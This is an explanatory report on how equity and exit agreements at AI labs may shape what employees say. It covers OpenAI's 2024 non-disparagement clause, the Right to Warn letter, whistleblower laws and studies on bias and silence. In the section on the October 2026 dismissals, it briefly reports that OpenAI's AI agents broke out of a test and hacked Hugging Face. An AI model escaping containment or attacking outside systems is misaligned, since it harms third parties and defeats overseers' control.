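# Golden handcuffs at AI labs: how equity and pay affect what employees say

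## How AI lab equity is earned, sold and lost

Golden handcuffs are pay that an employee loses, wholly or partly, by leaving. At OpenAI and Anthropic, much of this pay is equity: shares, options or other units whose value depends on the value of the company. The people who receive it also know things that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as how a model behaved in testing or whether managers dismissed a warning. Regulators, journalists and researchers therefore want them to say what they believe, even when it harms their employer. The worry is that staff with millions of dollars in equity say less than they believe, or come to believe what suits their financial interests.

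Equity's effect on what employees say depends partly on when it becomes theirs, when they can sell it, and how they can lose it.

### From grant to tender offer

Equity begins as a grant of shares or units, which the company promises when it hires an employee and may add to later. Some grants are options, which let employees buy shares at a price set on the grant date, so they profit only if the share price rises above it. Others are restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises to give employees free shares once they meet certain conditions.

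Employees earn their equity mainly by staying at the company. The equity they are granted becomes theirs gradually, or "vests", commonly over four years at technology companies. Often nothing vests in the first year, and equity then vests monthly or quarterly. Someone who leaves halfway through the schedule keeps the vested half and forfeits the rest.

A grant usually fixes a number of shares rather than a sum of money, so employees who leave before their shares vest give up more as the company's value rises. Investors had valued Anthropic at $58 billion by May 2025, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), a summary of reporting by the news outlet The Information. Eighteen months later the company listed at about $1.5 trillion. Someone who joined in May 2025 may hold unvested shares worth many times what the recruiter quoted. A rival employer can offer a good package at today's prices,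 but it has little reason to compensate them for all of that growth.

Vested equity in a private company has no open market, and staff may owe tax on it before they can sell any. They usually sell through a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges, typically with a limit on how much each person can sell. As of June 2026, OpenAI had completed at least eight such sales in five years, and Wilson estimates that its employees received more than $9 billion from them. Most of that seems to have come from a single sale in October 2025, when current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion, as Reuters reported. Anthropic ran its first buyback in May 2025 and arranged another sale early in 2026.

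For most of those years, a non-profit's board controlled OpenAI's for-profit arm, which gave its staff profit participation units instead of ordinary shares. An ordinary share makes its holder a part-owner, with a claim on whatever the company is worth after its debts. In 2024, a profit participation unit gave its holder a claim on profits the arm might one day distribute, with a cap on the total return. The arm had no profits to distribute, so in practice a unit was worth what investors would pay for it in a tender offer, and OpenAI decided who could take part. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised the arm as a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against profit, and moved its staff to conventional stock.

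OpenAI's staff still depend on tender offers to turn their shares into cash. In August 2026 the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told them it would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO*). OpenAI had filed confidentially for an IPO in June.

### The Anthropic listing and its lockups

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at an offer price of $83. A listing gives equity a daily public price, but staff can't sell everything immediately because they first face a lockup, a period after the listing in which holders may not sell.

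Anthropic's lockup on staff shares ends in stages. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*. For most holders the lockup ends after 180 days, in mid-May 2027, or after the first-quarter results if that is sooner. The seven cofounders wait up to 365 days, or until after the results for the third quarter of 2027, though they can sell a portion around the 180-day mark. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out both schedules. The founders also took nearly $2 billion from the offering itself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026).

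A lockup ties the holder's wealth to the share price for some months longer, whether or not the holder still works at the lab. It differs from golden handcuffs because a person who resigns during it keeps every vested share. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) makes clear that the lockup covers former employees too.

Anthropic's share price has moved a great deal. It closed at $97.17 on the first day and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. It then climbed to a record close of $111.78 on 2 December, according to 中国证券报's *道指七连涨、美股科技股承压，Anthropic股价创收盘新高* (2026). Two days later, it reached $124.17 and then fell to $114.44 within about 15 minutes of the opening bell, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

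### Whose $232 billion?

Press reports of the listing put the holdings of Anthropic's staff at $232 billion, a mean of nearly $44 million for each of about 5,300 employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) bases the figure on Anthropic's final prospectus, the document that describes a share offering to investors. The prospectus listed about 1.77 billion shares under outstanding options and 1.03 billion RSUs. Multiplying their total by $83 a share gives $232.5 billion.

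The total counts only awards, so it doesn't show how wealthy staff are. It leaves out shares they already own outright, and it ignores tax and the roughly $5.2 billion that option holders would have to pay to exercise their options, a small sum because the average exercise price is only $2.91. The RSUs in the total, worth about $85 billion, had not vested by the day of the listing. More than a third of the total was therefore money that staff would lose if they left, and any unvested options would add to that share.

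It is less clear who holds these awards, because Anthropic published only the aggregate. The total may include options that former employees still hold, while the 5,300 counts only people on the payroll at the end of September. The total probably excludes the cofounders' main stakes, which Fore puts at about $19.9 billion each, or some $139 billion for all seven. The lockup terms offer a rough check. *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a first-day allowance of 316 million shares for staff, former staff, consultants and non-founder directors and officers, with a cap of 10% of the group's locked-up securities. If the allowance equals the cap, the group holds about 3.2 billion shares and awards, enough to account for all 2.8 billion in the total without the founders.

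Even if the mean covered the right people, few of them would hold an amount close to it. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites compensation estimates from Hill.com that put up to 2,800 employees above $10 million and 600 early ones above $100 million. If 2,800 of 5,300 people are above $10 million, the median is only slightly more than $10 million, roughly a quarter of the mean. The top 600 would together hold at least $60 billion. These are model-based estimates, and Fore cites a lower count of at least 400 for the top group, but the distribution is clearly skewed.

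The skew matters for candour because people at the two ends face different pressures. An early engineer with $100 million, most of it vested, can afford to lose the rest and never work again. Someone who joined a year ago may have a much smaller holding, nearly all of it unvested. Many employees are either very rich or tightly bound by unvested equity, but not both, which the $44 million figure obscures.

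### Staying, silence, belief and selection

If an Anthropic engineer tells a reporter that the company takes safety seriously, her equity might have influenced the remark a lot or not at all.

An employee who talks to a reporter may still be at the company only because of her unvested shares. Without them, she might have resigned last year and now be talking to the same reporter as a critic. This staying effect influences whether people remain at the company, and it need not change what they say. On the morning of the listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether the new wealth would lead staff to leave. If departures cluster just after vesting dates and lockup releases, that is a sign that equity had been keeping people at the company, but not yet a sign that it had been keeping them quiet.

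An employee may also have doubts and keep them to herself. What she says in public then differs from what she says to friends, in an anonymous survey, or after she has left and sold her shares. The pressure to stay quiet comes mainly from equity that the company can still take away. This includes unvested shares, because dismissal ends vesting, but it includes vested shares only if the company has kept some power over them.

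Equity may also change what an employee believes, leaving her with no doubts to hide. In motivated reasoning, a person reaches a belief partly because it is welcome, but thinks it follows from the evidence. Anyone whose savings depend on Anthropic's success has a reason to welcome the idea that its success is good for the world. Vesting makes little difference to this bias, because vested shares she has not sold give her the same stake in the company's success as unvested ones. Neither an anonymous survey nor a legal right to speak would expose the bias, because she already says what she believes.

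The remaining possibility is that she thought well of Anthropic before she applied. Most people who consider a lab reckless do not join it, and employees who come to see it that way tend to leave. This is selection, a difference between groups caused by who joins, stays or leaves rather than by changes in the people themselves. Selection alone could make staff at any AI lab speak more favourably of it than outsiders do, even if they were all paid a flat salary. To rule it out, a researcher would need to know what the same people believed before they were granted equity, or compare employees whose equity differed for reasons unrelated to their views.

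The explanations mix. Anthropic's sale of early 2026 is a good example. Investors wanted to buy $6 billion of staff shares at a valuation of $350 billion, and they could not get that many, because employees preferred to keep theirs until the listing, according to a summary of Bloomberg's *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*. People who turn down cash at that price presumably believe that the company is worth more. This is decent evidence against the idea that lab staff privately expect the business to fail and merely put on a brave face. It says very little about whether they think the technology is safe, and it cannot show whether owning the shares made them optimists or optimists chose to work there. (On the financial question they were right.)

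### An invented example: 100,000 shares

In this hypothetical example, a lab grants an employee 100,000 shares, which vest in equal monthly parts over four years. Each share is worth $87.64, Anthropic's closing price on 23 November 2026. The figures below exclude tax and any exercise price.

After 18 of the 48 months, 37,500 shares have vested, worth about $3.29 million. The remaining 62,500 unvested shares are worth about $5.48 million. Each further month of work vests around $183,000 of equity, on top of salary.

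If she resigns, she keeps the $3.29 million and forfeits the $5.48 million. Her net loss is smaller, because she will presumably take another job. If her next employer pays her $100,000 a month in equity, she recovers $3 million over the same 30 months and ends up about $2.5 million worse off. She might lose almost nothing by moving to another leading lab, but could lose nearly the full $5.48 million by moving to a university or a safety charity. Unvested equity therefore gives the strongest reason to stay to people who would otherwise leave the industry altogether, and some of the likelier critics are surely among them.

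Now suppose she stays and considers saying something in public that her managers will dislike. If she puts the chance of dismissal at 10%, speaking costs her about $548,000 in expectation, before counting whatever her next job would make up. She might also worry about the share price, since a 1% fall would cost her about $33,000 on her vested shares. The price would have to drop by about 17% to match the expected cost of dismissal, and one employee's remark will hardly ever cause such a drop at a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The risk of dismissal should therefore matter far more than the share price to someone deciding whether to speak.

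The amount she would forfeit by resigning also changes with the share price. At the close of 2 December her unvested shares would have been worth $6.99 million, $1.5 million more than nine days earlier.

All of this assumes that the company cannot take back vested equity, which is called cancellation or clawback. If her contract allowed cancellation as a punishment for speaking, the same 10% risk would apply to the whole $8.76 million, and the expected cost would rise to about $876,000. Resigning first would no longer protect her, because the company could still take back the $3.29 million after she left. OpenAI's exit papers contained such a clause until 2024.

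## The 2024 OpenAI exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Piper (2024) revealed the clause in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published in Vox on 17 May 2024. She had seen the agreement OpenAI gave departing employees. It combined a non-disclosure agreement, which protects confidential information, with a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company even with true or already public information. The promise lasted for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

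### How the exit papers worked

Five days later Piper published the documents themselves. The threat depended on two of them, which an employee might see years apart. The first set out the rules of the holding company that managed staff equity, and required anyone who left OpenAI to sign a "general release" within 60 days or forfeit their vested units. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past events, so a new recruit who noticed this requirement had little reason to object. Employees received the second document, the release, only when they left, and it contained the lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI.

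The holding company's rules also let OpenAI reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, at its "sole and absolute discretion". OpenAI could also decide who took part in tender offers.

Departing employees also had little time to sign. In two cases Piper reviewed, the agreement expired after seven days, although the rules allowed 60. When one person asked for another week, an OpenAI representative insisted on the seven days. Another representative told someone who wanted two more weeks that not signing "could impact your equity".

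One departing employee found a lawyer and declined to sign. OpenAI then stopped mentioning cancellation of his units and told him he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. This made little difference to him, because he would have kept units he could not sell.

Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat to vested equity was "egregious and unusual". A court probably would not have enforced the promise, because a contract normally requires each side to give something and OpenAI was offering people only what they had already earned. But a departing employee with a week to decide and no lawyer could hardly count on that.

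### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on governance research at OpenAI since 2022. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it tried to build AI systems smarter than humans. thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, a newsletter post from June 2024, reprints his account. The exit paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI made it clear that he would lose his vested equity within 60 days if he refused to sign. He and his wife thought hard about it and decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical, and OpenAI accepted his decision.

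In an online comment that spring, Kokotajlo wrote that the equity he was giving up made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Later estimates put it at about $2 million. He also wrote that he did not yet know what he wanted to say about OpenAI, and that media attention scared him a bit. He was giving up the equity to keep the option of criticising the company later, though he remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

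By the end of May he had confirmed that he still held his vested equity. This fits OpenAI's statement that it never took any back, but it is weak evidence that the company had been bluffing. Sixty days from any date in April end on 31 May or later, and OpenAI dropped the policy on 23 May, after a week of bad press, so nobody knows what it would have done if Piper had not published.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, also refused to sign. By his account, OpenAI dismissed him shortly before his first equity vested, then offered him that equity, worth nearly $1 million, if he signed. His case was different because he did not yet own the equity.

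### Altman's apology and the release

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on 18 May that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", called it a genuine embarrassment, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

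No known case contradicts the first of these claims, but the claim of ignorance is harder to accept. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the holding company's papers, which included powers over vested equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Yet Kwon's signature was on one of the leaked letters, which said plainly that a departing employee had to sign within 60 days or lose the units. The signatures show that the threat was company policy, not something an overzealous personnel department had devised, but they don't prove that either man knew about it, because executives do sign papers they haven't read closely.

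On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It was releasing most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), and would remove non-disparagement clauses from future exit papers.

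The release excluded mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Piper believed that this exception covered Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had come from OpenAI. OpenAI told many others only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. Confidentiality duties stayed in place. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, noticed that the company had released him from the promise not to criticise it, but apparently not from the promise to keep that promise secret. He wrote to the personnel department for permission before he told anyone.

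OpenAI also kept control of tender offers. CNBC reported that in at least two of them, OpenAI let current staff sell up to $10 million each but former staff only $2 million. OpenAI responded to concerns by saying that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price, but it did not say how much they could sell, or whether they could sell at all. Later in June it said it would treat current and former staff alike.

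### Why an unused threat can work

We can't tell from a record of zero cancellations whether the threat worked. The company would have had no one to punish if the threat frightened everybody into signing, but it also would have punished no one if it never meant the threat and nobody took it seriously.

Suppose a departing employee has $2 million of vested equity and sees a 10% chance that OpenAI will cancel it if she refuses to sign. Refusing costs her $200,000 in expectation. Signing has no immediate drawback unless she already wants to criticize the company, and most people leaving a job don't. If she later wants to, each critical remark puts her equity at the same risk. She can't ask former colleagues whether OpenAI ever enforces the non-disparagement clause, because they aren't allowed to acknowledge it. Outsiders don't know that she has promised to stay silent and may assume she has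 no complaints.

It is hard to say how much silence the threat produced. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR after leaving OpenAI, signed the agreement and later sold all her OpenAI equity. She recalled that financial penalties never affected her decisions. In her experience, people held back criticism of labs more because of confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power over researchers and their colleagues, and the wish to remain a neutral expert. But she also said it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity, so her case is little evidence about people who had understood the threat. Schlatter left before OpenAI gave its staff equity, and his promise was still enough to keep him quiet until he had permission.

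### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too. In July 2024 its cofounder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had never tied them to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. Departing employees who declined a severance agreement presumably lost the severance pay but kept their vested shares. McCandlish said Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June and would not enforce old ones against anyone raising safety concerns. He added that people were free to say they had signed. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who had worked at Anthropic, replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to mention it, and that Anthropic had since released him.

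### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's release memo, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked for guarantees from every company building advanced AI. They argued that the companies know much more than outsiders about the dangers of their systems, and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet illegal. They called on companies:

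- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit";
- to give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

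Thirteen people signed, eleven of them current or former OpenAI staff. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current lab employee to sign openly was Nanda, who said he had no complaint against his present or former employer. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed the letter anonymously, even though OpenAI had just promised that vested equity was safe. The current employees' caution is easy to explain because they could still lose their jobs. The former employees may have doubted the promise, worried about future tender offers, or simply disliked publicity.

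The first request protects only "vested" benefits. A company would break it by cancelling a critic's vested shares or excluding her from a tender offer, but not by making her forfeit unvested shares. Only the last request rules out retaliation in general, and it covers only people who have published confidential information.

The companies committed to very little in reply. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Google declined to comment.

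Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that few specific allegations came with the letter. Kokotajlo made only one in the press coverage, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this but later confirmed that it had tried an early version in India without prior approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. The signers may have had little more to reveal, or the confidentiality agreements they were protesting may have kept them from saying more.

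### The case for confidentiality

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblower protections should exist but thought the letter was a serious error. He argued that confidential information from a leading lab can be dangerous in itself, and that the signers wanted a policy that would in effect let safety staff disclose it on their own judgement. He also feared that the letter would damage the trust that gives safety staff their influence, because product teams will stop inviting a colleague to meetings if they expect her to try to stop a launch or attack it afterwards. He said lab leaders had long let staff talk about AI risk in public, on the sole condition that they not share confidential information.

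Amanda Askell of Anthropic disputed the point about meetings. She said colleagues included her in launch discussions because they trusted her to be reasonable, even though they knew her ethical concerns might delay a launch. Jacob Hilton, one of the signers, defended the letter, arguing that the labs had made public safety commitments and that an employee who saw her company break one could turn only to the company.

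Achiam's objection applies mainly to the last request. Banning non-disparagement agreements would not expose secrets, because confidentiality agreements already protect them. His idea of a single red line is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's exit agreements, which had forbidden departing employees to criticise the company even on the basis of public information.

thezvi backed the letter's other requests but thought the one on confidential disclosures went too far, partly because no company could credibly promise not to retaliate. He has a better case than the signers admitted. The letter says staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but someone has to decide whether a process is adequate and whether it has failed, and under the letter that would often be the employee with the grievance. thezvi suggested instead that an employee who believes the danger is extreme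 should break the rules and accept the consequences. That would keep most secrets safe, but it relies on people being willing to risk their careers, and the four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously.

A regulator that could receive secrets in confidence would ease the conflict. Employees could report concerns without having to trust their managers, and the company would not have to worry about disgruntled employees publishing its technical work.

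### What companies and lawmakers have done since

The labs have made the most progress on non-disparagement. OpenAI dropped its clause in May 2024. That October, Anthropic committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safeguards for more capable models, not to use such clauses to discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. It also said that any non-disparagement clause it did use would let people disclose that the clause existed. Both changes are company policies, which the companies can revise.

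Internal channels for raising concerns have also improved. Askell said in June 2024 that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its scaling policy, and OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns later that year. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires large AI developers to let safety staff report anonymously inside the company, give the employee who reported monthly updates, and regularly inform directors and officers.

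SB 53 also forbids retaliation and bars contracts that would stop protected reports. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who discovers a problem may not be protected. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the matter, but the act does not protect them if they go to a newspaper or an independent safety organisation.

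In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced a federal bill that would go further, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect staff and contractors across the industry who report AI security vulnerabilities or serious dangers to public safety, even where no law has been broken, and companies could not make them sign those rights away. The bill was still in committee at the end of 2025 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

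Because Anthropic is now a listed company, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects its employees if they report suspected fraud against shareholders to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. Listed companies make formal statements to investors about their risks and safeguards, and an employee who reasonably believes that one of these statements is fraudulent can report it with legal protection, though being reckless with a dangerous model is not itself securities fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, also pays rewards for tips that lead to large penalties. An SEC rule that already applied to private companies forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether the company's agreements broke this rule.

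What remains unmet is the demand for protection when staff take confidential concerns to the public or to an independent organisation.

### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Early reports said they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the company had invited METR to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

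ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not say publicly what each researcher had done.

The researchers gave a different account. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead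 of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's models to the press and said the abrupt dismissals had left colleagues afraid to speak.

Whistleblower law probably wouldn't help the dismissed researchers if the case is about sharing information with outsiders. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, wrote on social media that California protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He added that it probably shouldn't protect the latter (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He was writing before the researchers had given their accounts, and he withheld judgement on whether the dismissals were right.

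Korbak's case also isn't typical whistleblowing, because OpenAI had brought METR in. The dispute is about how he dealt with an authorised investigator, and without the messages an outsider can't tell whether he carelessly breached security or OpenAI used that allegation as a pretext. The three researchers spoke under their own names within days of losing their jobs, so any chilling effect would be on the colleagues who stayed. The only evidence of such an effect so far comes from the people OpenAI dismissed.

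## Experiments and company data on money, judgement and silence

Most of the evidence from inside AI labs comes from people in dispute with their employer. Researchers studying lawsuits, auditors and ordinary companies have better evidence, because they can randomly assign people to a side or compare firms before and after a change in the law. Their experiments mainly test what people believe, and the company data mainly cover whether people stay silent.

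### Taking sides and judging evidence

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues asked pairs of students to settle a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony and other evidence from a real case in Texas. A judge had read the same pages and set an award of $30,560, which the students didn't know. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed the award and named a fair settlement. A guess within $5,000 of the judge's figure earned a $1 bonus. They then had half an hour to agree. Every five minutes of deadlock cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award applied. Each $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar.

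Some pairs learned who was the plaintiff and who was the defendant before they read the file. The others learned their sides just before negotiating, after they had read the file and made their predictions. Every pair had the same facts and the same money at stake, so the two groups differed only in whether they knew their side while reading. Earlier experiments had found that people with more slanted predictions settled less often, but stubbornness might have caused both. Changing when people learned their side ruled out that explanation.

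Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, reports that students who knew their side before reading the facts made guesses that favoured it. Pairs of these students also took longer to settle, and failed to settle more often, than pairs who learned their sides after reading. The difference suggests that people slant facts more easily while reading them than afterwards. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explains the reasoning behind the design, which is that it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made. Another possible explanation is that the students who learned their sides late had already written down an impartial guess and felt bound by it.

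The experiment shows more about what people believe than about how candid they are. The students knew that their opponents would not see their guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate. A lab employee reading a safety evaluation of her own company's model is in the same position as the students who knew their side first.

Later work supports the finding only in part. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment on computers. Pairs who knew their sides early again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses fit the data, favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner call the replication a success, which seems generous. It is doubtful how far the bias disrupts bargaining, but the gap between the two sides' predictions has appeared in several experiments.

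*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) also tested a remedy for this bias, giving the same lawsuit to business students. In 26 ordinary pairs, plaintiffs' guesses of the ruling averaged $21,783 more than defendants', and nine pairs failed to settle. Another 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their guesses differed by an average of $4,676, and only one pair failed to settle. The instructions also warned students that rulings tend to disappoint both sides, so some may have adjusted their guesses to suit the experimenters. But in earlier work by the same group, simply warning people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponents and thought themselves immune.

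In the lawsuit, money and loyalty favoured the same side, since a plaintiff earned more from a larger settlement. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) separated the two. In the experiment, 112 people negotiated the sale of a fictional company in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. Some advisers earned a flat $9, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some depended on a bonus that their client could award afterwards.

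After advising their clients, the advisers gave valuations that only the experimenters saw. Eight accounting and finance professors had valued the company at $14 million, and an adviser who came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3. Sellers' advisers still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. When asked how far their role had shifted their valuations, sellers' advisers said about $0.9 million and buyers' advisers about $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap between the two groups.

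The pay scheme did not significantly affect the private valuations. Even the advisers on a flat fee, who could only lose money by being biased, favoured their clients. A third experiment, in which every adviser earned a flat fee, produced the same kind of gap. Paying lab staff only in salary would therefore probably not make them impartial, because working for one side can be enough to bias them.

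The experiment is weaker evidence that equity adds nothing, because it had only about 19 advisers on each pay scheme and the most direct incentive was 50 cents for every million dollars on the price. Pay affected what the advisers told their clients more than what they privately believed. Those hoping for a bonus endorsed their client's valuation outright only 17% of the time, against about half for the others, and two-thirds of the changes they suggested pushed the price further in the client's favour.

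Moore and colleagues suggest that someone who takes a position for pay can attribute it to the money and keep her beliefs, while someone who takes it out of loyalty has no such explanation and may change her beliefs to match. If so, an engineer who openly works for the money might judge her lab more impartially than one who is there for the mission.

The bias affects professionals as well as students and casual volunteers. Moore and colleagues also gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors. Those told to imagine that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for an outside investor, even though no money depended on the answer. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glockner (2014) confirmed that the bias can persist after the role ends. Their participants acted as prosecutors or defence counsel, then stopped and predicted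 the court's ruling. They remained biased even though they expected a substantial payment for accuracy. A former lab employee who has sold all her shares may likewise keep seeing things from the company's side.

### Money and whistleblowing

In the company data, by contrast, at least some employees probably know that something is wrong. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines the stock options that firms gave to ordinary employees while misstating their accounts. Exposing a fraud usually lowers the share price, which can leave options nearly worthless. Employees who hold options therefore have a reason to stay quiet, and managers with something to hide have a reason to grant them.

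The study covered 663 firms that faced litigation over misreporting between 1996 and 2011. Fortune (2017) reported that these firms issued 14% more options during the alleged misreporting. They granted more than comparable firms did, and more than they did in their own years without violations. Among the firms accused of misreporting, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

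Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to the question about AI labs, because it links ordinary employees' equity with silence at real companies. But the link could have other causes. A firm that is short of cash may pay staff in options and also have a motive to inflate its profits. Options may have led some employees to help with the misreporting, which would give them their own conduct to hide. Sloan (2016), in a discussion published with the paper, called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" and asked for further research. The data also can't distinguish employees who hid their suspicions from those who had none. An accountant with valuable options may find it easier to accept that an odd entry is legitimate, and so see nothing to report.

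Equity could also encourage people to speak. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, a 2020 conference paper, presents the argument that executives with stock should be more willing to report fraud, because long-term shareholders benefit when someone stops it before it grows. The paper also cites evidence against this, including a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman in which unrestricted stock reduced whistleblowing. At an AI lab, the argument applies better to internal warnings than to public ones. An engineer who thinks a flaw could ruin the company has a financial reason to tell her managers, but telling a newspaper may hurt the share price.

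Cash rewards give a clearer incentive to speak. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined all reported fraud cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed them. In a 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues credited employees with 19% of detections, more than the media or industry regulators. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, people whose job was to look for fraud found only 35% of cases.

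*Who detects corporate fraud* (Business Ethics, 2010) quotes the study's conclusion that employees generally seemed to lose by speaking up. The exception was fraud against the government, where US law lets a private person bring a "qui tam" suit and keep part of the money recovered. The study's 2007 draft found that these rewards affected detection without producing more frivolous suits.

This is evidence about candour because the rewards pay people to disclose what they know, though a reward may also make them look harder for fraud. Fraud against the government may also differ from other fraud in ways unrelated to rewards. For example, a false bill to a public health programme may leave clearer records than an overoptimistic profit forecast. The study also misses any fraud that nobody exposed. Call and colleagues' later results fit the idea that money affects who reports, but they don't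 test rewards. Congress created the SEC's reward programme for securities fraud in 2010, so rewards now extend well beyond government contracts.

### When the law narrows secrecy agreements

Many employees who have no equity have still promised to keep quiet. Most private employers in the United States use non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreements, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark*. From 2019, three states barred firms from using such agreements to hide unlawful conduct. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) used these laws to study how workers reviewed their employers on Glassdoor.

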